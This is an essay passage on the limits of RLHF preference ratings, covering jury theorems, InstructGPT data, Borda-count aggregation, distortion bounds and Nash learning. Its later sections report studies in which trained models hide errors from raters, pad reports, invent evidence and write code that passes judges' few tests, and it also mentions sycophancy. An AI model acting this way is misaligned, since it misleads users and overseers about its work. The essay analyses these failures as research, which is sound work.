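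Not every judge has to be competent. Hawthorne presents versions of the theorem in which voters need only a very moderate ability, on average, to recognise the better of two proposals. If about half the judges on a 101-member panel guess and the rest are right 70% of the time, their average accuracy is about 60%, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is encouraging for preference training, where people also choose the better of two options and can't all be expected to know the subject.

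### Which of the conditions ratings meet

Preference ratings roughly fit the argument for trusting many judges, since each rater chooses between two answers. But both answers can be false, and then even a perfect vote selects only the less bad one.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at OpenAI, most comparisons had no majority vote, because only one contractor judged each of them to save money. If that contractor was wrong about a drug dose, no other judge could outvote the mistake. The developer pools the judgements later, by fitting one reward model to judgements about thousands of different questions. If one rater is fooled by an invented reference but others reject invented references in other answers, the reward model can still learn that answers with invented references usually lose. This kind of pooling can correct scattered errors about what makes a good answer, but it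 is much less able to correct errors about particular facts.

Pooling ratings from people who know different things is closer to Aristotle's supper, to which many people contribute, than to Condorcet's jury, whose members all vote on the same question. One rater may know cooking and another contract law, and each contributes where they know something. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, which encouraged raters to contribute in this way.

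The raters were not independent. They worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI had chosen them partly because their rankings agreed with its researchers' own. All the pairs taken from one ranking also record one person's opinion at one sitting. Ouyang and colleagues found these pairs so closely related that mixing them together as separate judgements made a reward model overfit and do worse on new comparisons.

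The instructions and the chat room were reasonable, since they probably made the raters more competent. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and their competence are fundamentally in tension. This tension can arise when some questions are misleading. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time overall. Four-fifths of the questions are straightforward, and each rater gets them right 72% of the time. The rest involve a widespread misconception, and each rater gets them right only 12% of the time. A panel of 101 will answer nearly all the straightforward questions correctly and nearly all the others incorrectly, so it is right about 80% of the time. A panel of a million would do no better. Across all the questions, the raters beat chance but their errors are correlated. Within each kind of question their errors are independent, but on the misleading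 ones the raters do not beat chance.

Agreement between raters does not by itself show that they are accurate. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two independent raters are each right with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 72.6% when $p$ is about 84% or about 16%. Shared tastes or shared instructions could also produce the same figure, whether or not the raters were right.

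### What InstructGPT's raters achieved

OpenAI's case for human ratings in 2022 was more practical. Much of what people want from an assistant has no correct answer. About 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. If someone asks for a short story about a bear at the beach, there is little to measure besides readers' opinions of the story.

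Ouyang and colleagues tested the alternative by also training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, which tend to have answers that a program can score. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and the T0-trained model 79% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to ordinary GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a few examples of how to follow instructions.

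Asking raters whether a model trained on their own choices is better is somewhat circular. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the original forty raters. However, the second group were also contractors from the same two firms, and they were judging answers to other people's requests.

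Determining whether the ratings also made the model more truthful requires separating two stages of training. Raters first wrote good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Training on preferences began only after this supervised stage. In its announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI credits people's involvement in training with making its models more truthful. The post's figures, which combine models of different sizes, show what each stage contributed.

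| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitating written answers | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers with invented material, on tasks where the user supplied the facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that people commonly believe. Imitation did not improve this score, but preference training doubled it. This is the best result for defenders of ratings, especially because one would expect a crowd to do worst on common misconceptions. The raters probably did not correct those misconceptions one by one. OpenAI suggests that preference training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. If so, raters only had to favour better answers when the model produced them and did not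 need to know the answers beforehand, much as the guest at a feast does not need to know how to cook.

Ouyang and colleagues told the raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Hedging alone does not explain InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA, because Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3.

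The row on invented material shows the opposite. Imitating written answers cut the rate from 41% to 8%, and preference training then raised it to 17% (the paper's own figure for InstructGPT is 21%). InstructGPT still invented less than GPT-3, but that improvement came from imitating the written answers, and training on ratings reversed part of it. Yet raters preferred InstructGPT to the largest model from the imitation stage 73% of the time. A model can therefore become more popular while becoming less accurate on something raters could have checked against the text in front of them. This does not mean that raters liked the inventions, since such tasks made up less than a quarter of the prompts and InstructGPT may have won on the others.

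Two smaller results fit this reading. The small InstructGPT that raters preferred to the full-size GPT-3 did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Preference training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing in some of the original training text, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

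These results come from a 2022 model that made many mistakes an ordinary reader could see, such as ignoring the request altogether. A crowd is useful for catching such mistakes. As models stop making them, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that most people miss, and the raters' advantage over chance may shrink on the errors developers still need to find.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more recent case. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that the training run looked good on OpenAI's metrics. After release, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". One failed release is not enough to estimate how often preference and correctness diverge. But it resembles the misleading questions in the made-up case above, because if most users like having their beliefs confirmed,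 collecting more clicks only strengthens the wrong signal.

### Liking an answer and believing it

One objection is that Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to preference ratings, however many raters there are, because his judges report what they believe, while raters report which answer they like better.

Part of the reply is that appeal and accuracy are less separate than they look. People seldom like an answer they know to be false, at least when they need to act on it. Developers can also ask raters for a judgement rather than a reaction. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" for the raters. They told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This still relies on what raters would like, but most people would not like an assistant to mislead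 them.

When raters' tastes vary, votes based on appeal add noise, which a larger crowd averages out. Suppose that half of all votes come from raters who judge the truth and are right 60% of the time, while the other half simply go to the more appealing answer. If the true answer is the more appealing one for half of the raters, votes based on appeal are right 50% of the time, and votes overall are right 55% of the time. The majority of 101 such votes is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right over 99% of the time.

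The result is very different if the false answer appeals to everyone. Let $a$ be the share of votes decided by appeal. Each vote is now right with probability $(1-a) \times 0.6$, which falls below one half when $a$ exceeds one sixth. If raters judge correctly 80% of the time, the threshold rises to three eighths. Above the threshold, a bigger crowd is more likely to be wrong. The defence of ratings can therefore allow for raters who are swayed by charm, but it requires that they differ in what charms them, or that charm and truth usually go together.

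Aristotle compared stirring a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approved of the Areopagus, an old Athenian court, for forbidding speakers to stray from the point. A developer can similarly give raters pairs of answers that match in tone and length, so that the raters have less to judge by besides the content.

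## The view that the fault lies in averaging people who disagree

Condorcet's judges disagree because some of them are mistaken. Raters may also disagree because they want different things, and then there is no error for a larger panel to correct. Social choice theorists object that preference training treats both kinds of disagreement the same way, by giving each answer a single score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the assistant mentions it less often. This saves most users a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

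In this example, family income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", meaning information that affects the ratings but that the reward model never receives. The rater's identity is usually hidden too, because developers pool ratings anonymously. The rater's standard of judgement is also hidden if some raters looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting does with disagreement

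Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context divides the raters, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind the result to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

The reason is fairly simple. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the win rates that the scores predict for each answer $a$ have the same average as its actual win rates:

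$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

If the left side were smaller than the right, raising $r_a$ would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the highest actual average gets the highest score.

Suppose a user lists their savings and asks whether they can afford to quit their job. A blunt answer says no. A hedged answer explains what the decision depends on but reaches no conclusion. A refusal tells the user to see a financial adviser. Suppose also that 51% of raters rank the blunt answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last, while the other 49% rank the hedged answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last.

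| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against hedged | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Hedged | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| Refusal | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority prefers the blunt answer to each rival, but the hedged answer has the highest average and therefore the highest score. Solving the equations puts the hedged answer's score 0.71 above the blunt answer's, and the refusal's score 0.80 below the blunt answer's. At β = 5, starting from a base policy that gives each answer equally often, the trained model gives the hedged answer about 97% of the time.

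These scores imply that 67% of raters prefer hedged to blunt, when only 49% do. They also describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, who in this case ranks hedged first, blunt second and refusal last, a ranking that nobody on the panel has.

Including the refusal changes the result even though no rater ranks it first. If raters had compared only the blunt and hedged answers, blunt would have won 51 to 49. With pairs drawn at random, hedged overtakes blunt once refusals make up more than 2% of the answers. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model may phrase one answer in many slightly different ways, and that the number of near-copies can also change the scores. Giving less weight to answers with many near-copies can fix this, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

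A step that looks like cleaning the data can also change which answer wins, and so which half of the public gets the answer it wants. Halpern and colleagues show that if a developer first reduces the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, the fit follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Blunt wins both of its contests, so it now gets the highest score.

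Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone who wants the blunt answer falsely ranks the hedged one last, the hedged answer's average falls to 49%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and the blunt answer wins with 51%. In a panel of 100, at least 48 of those 51 raters would have to join in, which strangers could hardly arrange, though a closer contest would take fewer.

### When the compromise is the wrong answer

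The hedged answer may not deserve to lose. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority likes and everyone else dislikes. Its critics reply that this rewards blandness. Whether they are right about a particular question depends on how much people care, which a ranking does not record.

The table below gives two sets of values that fit the same rankings. The values range from 0 (useless) to 1 (the best possible answer).

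| Answer | If the majority only mildly prefers blunt: value to the 51% / the 49% | Average | If the majority strongly prefers blunt: value to the 51% / the 49% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 / 0 | 0.51 | 1 / 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Hedged | 0.9 / 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 / 1 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 / 0.9 | 0.44 |

If the majority finds a hedged answer nearly as useful as a blunt one and the minority gets nothing from the blunt one, the hedged answer is clearly better on average. If the majority needs a decision and the minority only slightly dislikes bluntness, the blunt answer is better. Raters who always choose the answer they value more would submit the same ratings in both cases, so the reward model would score the hedged answer highest in both.

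Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data. Bradley–Terry fitting can fail even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. They also show that it ranks answers correctly when the hidden differences scatter raters' values around each answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer. A rater's passing mood might have that effect, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because information about the grant divides rich and poor students far more than most other advice would.

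An average also hides who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that RLHF harms some people and benefits others, compared with the policy that is best on average. When the majority strongly prefers bluntness and everyone gets the hedged answer, each person in the majority loses 0.9 and each person in the minority gains 0.2.

### How large the loss can be

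Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as "distortion", which is the average benefit of the best achievable policy divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all the ways people's values could differ. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

In their model, raters choose with some randomness. A rater who values A at $u_A$ and B at $u_B$ picks A with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_A-u_B))$, where κ is the choice sharpness. A larger κ means that raters pick the answer they value more with greater reliability. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the optimisation pressure β.)

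Some randomness is helpful because ratings then reflect how much people care. At κ = 5, a rater who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 62% of the time, and one who values it 1.0 more picks it 99.3% of the time. But strong preferences still count for less than they should, because the second rater cares ten times as much and moves the vote only about four times as far from 50%.

Suppose that a fifth of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. At κ = 5, A and B each win half of the comparisons, so the ratings do not show which one has the devoted minority. Yet A gives an average benefit of 0.20 and B only 0.08, so choosing between them by coin toss gives 0.14 on average. If there are a hundred answers and only one has devoted followers, a guess nearly always misses it, and users get about two-fifths of the benefit they could have had.

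Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. The fraction on the left compares how steeply the choice probability rises for a nearly indifferent rater with how steeply it rises on average between no difference and the largest possible one. Oddly, more reliable raters make the guarantee worse. Someone who always picks the answer they value more gives no hint of whether they value it slightly more or enormously more.

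If nothing limits how far training can move the model from the base policy, RLHF ends up always giving the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at least about κ for large κ, which is roughly twice the best possible distortion, and at most the square of the expression above.

| κ | Chance of picking the best possible answer over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Ceiling for RLHF with no limit on leaving the base policy |
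|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

Adding a limit can make RLHF far worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in κ. The proof uses three answers, X, Y and Z. In an example with κ = 10, almost everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while one user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. Both X and Y lose nearly every comparison with Z, but Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000 and X only 2.2 times, because the few users who value Y almost always choose it over Z. If raters hardly ever compare X and Y directly, the reward model scores Y above X.

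This mistake matters only if the trained model cannot give Z, which scores highest. Suppose the base policy almost never produces Z, and the limit on training is too tight to change that. Training then moves the model to Y rather than X. The average benefit is 0.0002, while X would have given 0.1, which is 500 times as much. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed κ.

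### Nash learning from human feedback

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer fits a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, rather than giving each answer its own score. Training is then a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer. In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself. The goal is a policy at Nash equilibrium, meaning that no permitted policy would win more than half of the comparisons against it.

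If one answer beats every other by a majority, and nothing limits how far training can go, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. Sometimes no answer does, because a majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, even though every rater is consistent. If the three majorities are equally large, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A reward model would have to rank the three or score them equally.

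Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, whether or not there is a limit on how far the policy can move from the base policy. In the proof, let $W$ be the average benefit of the Nash policy and $W^*$ that of the best permitted policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one. Its win rate exceeds one half by at most $(\kappa/4)\,W-(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)\,W^*$, because of the shape of the choice curve. This bound therefore cannot be negative, and rearranging it gives exactly the limit on $W^*/W$. RLHF has a weaker guarantee because it compares its choice and the best policy only indirectly, through the other answers in the data, and loses information on both sides of the comparison.

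Nash learning would correctly favour X over Y, because users prefer X in 73% of direct comparisons. It would help less with the panel that disagreed about hedging. It would give everyone the blunt answer, so the 49% would never see the answer they want. The blunt answer is right if the majority cares a great deal. If the majority cares only a little, users would get 0.51 of a possible 0.95. Nash learning has the best worst case, but it still gives everyone the same policy.

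### The reply that RLHF does reasonably well

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) defends RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner", where "utilitarian" means aiming for the highest average benefit. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it answers. The new paper argues that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the base policy gives, and is not inherent in RLHF. In the example with X, Y and Z, most comparisons involved Z, which the base policy almost never produced.

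Gölz and colleagues left open the case where these two distributions match. Oko and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF is then at most of order κ, the best order any method can guarantee. When the distributions differ, the distortion is of order κB in what they call a representative regime, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the base policy. The logarithm keeps the distortion modest in most cases. If an answer is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as in the base policy, the logarithm is about 7, and if it is a million times as common, about 14.

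The result holds only if each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that rater's own values, and if the developer clips the rewards, which means setting any score outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. The κB formula also applies only to a particular range of strengths for the penalty on leaving the base policy. Because "of order κ" allows for an unknown constant factor, the result does not establish that RLHF comes close to 2.5 at κ = 5.

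A developer can come close to satisfying the matching condition by collecting ratings on fresh answers from the model it is about to train. Reusing ratings of other models' answers may not satisfy it. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That is a convincing answer to the exponential bound, but it does not help the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, because a policy can have a high average benefit and still fail a minority badly.

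### How far the theory describes deployed models

The worst case can differ greatly from the usual case. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that general guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that work well on realistic data. These guarantees can also be too optimistic, because a method may fail badly when conditions change or people vote strategically.

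Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, in which everyone chose the coffee they had rated higher. They measured distortion by comparing what each of six overlapping groups got with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. In theory, distortion has no upper limit when choices follow ratings this strictly, but under Nash learning it averaged only 1.28 for the worst-served group.

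That is still a loss of about a fifth for that group. Serving the four coffees at random did better by this measure, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups. The coffee study did not test RLHF, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. People also probably differ less over coffee than over politics or religion, so the study's moderate figures do not rule out larger losses elsewhere.

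Siththaranjan and colleagues came closest to testing this view on language-model ratings. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset. Then they counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

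| Ratings used for training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Predicts which answer raters found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Its training data didn't show which standard each rater had applied, so an answer's helpfulness could outweigh its harmfulness in the score. This confirms that averaging over hidden context has practical effects. But the raters disagreed because the developer gave them different instructions, which a developer can record, and not because their tastes differed. The experiment also tested reward models from 2023, not the behaviour of an assistant trained on them.

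Real reward models use the same parameters to score all answers to all questions, so they can't set each answer's score independently, as the models in the theory can. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, which Borda count would never do. Agreement among raters should make such failures rare, but they mean that a developer's reward model doesn't always follow the voting rule in the theory.

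The theory also assumes that people know what benefits them and that the raters resemble the users. If 60% of raters believe a falsehood, the other 40% merely have different tastes under the social-choice model, and an answer that pleases both groups may count as a good compromise. Averaging is not at fault in that case. The objection to averaging is strongest for questions of tone, length, risk and values, where no fact would settle the disagreement.

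### What other rules would cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a fairly easy change to the reward model: estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that raters disagree about the answer. The developer can then judge answers by the bottom of the range. Doing this with the combined data cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But this method penalises any answer that divides people, including a correct answer to a controversial question.

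Asking people to rate answers on a scale would, in theory, recover the average value directly. But one person's 8 may be another's 6, and people who hold extreme views or exaggerate would have more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Developers could also keep comparisons but collect more from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that under fairly mild conditions, two linked comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then aim for something other than the highest average. For example, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest, but many people would think the first fairer. The developer would have to record which ratings came from the same person and use a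 rule that takes those links into account. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons do not improve the worst case for RLHF or Nash learning, which ignore the links.

Nash learning needs no new kind of rating, but the model must keep playing a game against itself instead of searching for a high score. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can also shift the equilibrium, although exact copies do no harm.

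All these methods still give everyone the same policy. Brodkey and colleagues instead trained a policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to. This reduced the distortion for the worst-served group of coffee drinkers from 1.28 to 1.08. But the guaranteed margin of error for a group that makes up 1% of users is about ten times as large as for the whole population, so reducing it to the population's level would take about a hundred times as many ratings. The developer also has to choose the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, and many users would not want to disclose their income or religion.

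Fitting a separate reward model to each person would remove the averaging. It would suit the speech to the listener, as Socrates wanted in the *Phaedrus*, but a personal reward model learns only what its user prefers, not what is good for them. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and that some researchers therefore want to limit it. An applicant who likes hearing that their cover letter is ready would hear it more often, because no other raters' preferences would offset theirs.

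## The view that the fault lies in what raters can check

A personal reward model would still learn only from its user's judgement, and users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Other critics therefore argue that ratings go wrong whenever raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, however the developer combines the ratings.

Raters may lack the knowledge, time or access they need to check an answer. Someone without medical training cannot judge a drug dose. A doctor can, but three minutes is too short to check a summary of forty pages of notes. Even with enough time, the doctor cannot check the summary without seeing the notes. Plato's jury of children lacked knowledge, but access matters more now that assistants search the web and run programs out of the user's sight.

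### A report without the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the lack of access mathematically. In its examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only part of what happens. The version below follows the paper's reasoning with made-up numbers.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to install a program, and the rater reads the assistant's report but not the computer's log. The installation works half the time. A working program is worth 10 to the user, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A reported failure is worth −2 because the user has to clean up the mess, and an unreported failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later.

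When a report doesn't mention the installation, the rater has to guess why. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant tried, failed and didn't say so, and a 90% chance that it never tried, the rater would give the report an expected value of 0.1 × (−5), or −0.5.

| What the assistant does | Average real value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports any error | 4 | 4 |
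| Tries, and leaves out any error | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant not to report errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". Reporting them would look better only to a rater who thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 40%.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the usual report lists only errors, so it doesn't mention a successful installation. The assistant can add a long account of every step, but when the installation has worked, reading the account lowers the user's utility by 1. The table compares a sceptical rater with a trusting one. When a report doesn't mention the installation, the sceptical rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it succeeded and otherwise assumes it was never attempted, while the trusting rater puts the chance of success at 80%.

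| What the assistant does | Average real value | Value to the sceptical rater | Value to the trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports only errors | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries, and adds a long account | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The sceptical rater teaches the assistant to pad its reports, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification". With the trusting rater, the assistant learns to do nothing, because saying nothing gets most of the credit that a working program would get. With these numbers, the best behaviour never looks best to the rater, whatever their level of trust.

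Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, gave a household version of the example when Filan interviewed him in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather play than clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, although this takes longer and blocks their view of the television.

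The general argument is short. Let $G(s)$ be the real value of a course of events $s$, let $o(s)$ be the report it produces, and let $B(s'\mid o)$ be the probability that a rater who has read report $o$ gives to $s'$. The rater can judge only by the expected value given the report:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overvalue what a policy does, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they undervalue it. A policy's apparent value is its real value plus $E^+$ minus $E^-$. Suppose the policy that looks best is not the best. Its apparent value is higher than the best policy's and its real value is lower, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Raters must therefore overvalue it more than the best policy (deceptive inflation), undervalue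 it less (overjustification), or both. Lang and colleagues prove this on the condition that the same events always produce the same report.

This proof does not require the model to intend anything or to know what raters believe. Emmons told Filan that the definition covers behaviour a model finds by trial and error, as long as it leaves people with worse beliefs and earns a better rating.

The proof also separates this view from the others. It assumes a single rater with fixed values, so there is no disagreement to average, and it allows unlimited comparisons, so adding more raters who read the same reports would not help. The same applies to DPO.

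The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it depends on raters misjudging the model. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback without seeing anything. Real raters fall somewhere between that ideal and the raters in the theorem, and may learn to distrust silent reports. Only experiments can show how often they are fooled.

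### Judges with three minutes

In the best-known experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after this training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the experiment and appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

One task, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension. The model picks one of two possible answers to a question about a passage and argues for it. Each passage is about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. The other task, APPS, tests programming. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

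Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python well. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model using one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable approximation of their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

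| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. Random guessing on the reading task would give an error rate of 50%, so the judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group was slacking.

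Wen and colleagues also looked at how the answers misled people. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsense, while the trained version made up statistics that fitted its answer. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the few tests judges thought of. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its code was clear enough for the judge to find the error.

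When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less, so the trouble came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers presented their main result as a product of ordinary training, whereas earlier experiments had used models built to mislead.

### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the training was ordinary. They had planned to build on the work and first reran the reading experiment with its published code. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

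They traced this to what they consider major bugs. The code cut every story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not receive the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check whether it did, so the language model was left to learn how to sound convincing.

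Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena ratings. They gave both models the whole story, replaced the language model with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They conclude that the published effects are probably much too large.

Their evidence has gaps too. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they did not retrain the other reading model or the programming model. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might reward dense ones, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

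They also attribute all of the misleading behaviour in their simulation to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again in one of their own tests, keeping the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but the telltale pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or prompts must therefore have mattered as well.

The critique first appeared as a post of the same title (December 2025), with a reply from the original team. The team said the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because people with little time cannot check long documents either. They still call the result unintended because they had not prompted or rewarded deception, though they accept that others may define "unintended" differently. They also defended shortening the text as common practice, but conceded that the largest companies may be able to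 afford training on full-length text.

This reply would be more convincing if the original paper had explained the choice. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text describes a standard process and does not mention that the model was given only a fragment of each story. A developer who wanted correct answers would be very unlikely to train a model on questions it could not answer.

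The two sides disagree less about the general claim than their papers' titles suggest. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' own feedback. But they deny that the experiment shows how often it happens with hired raters.

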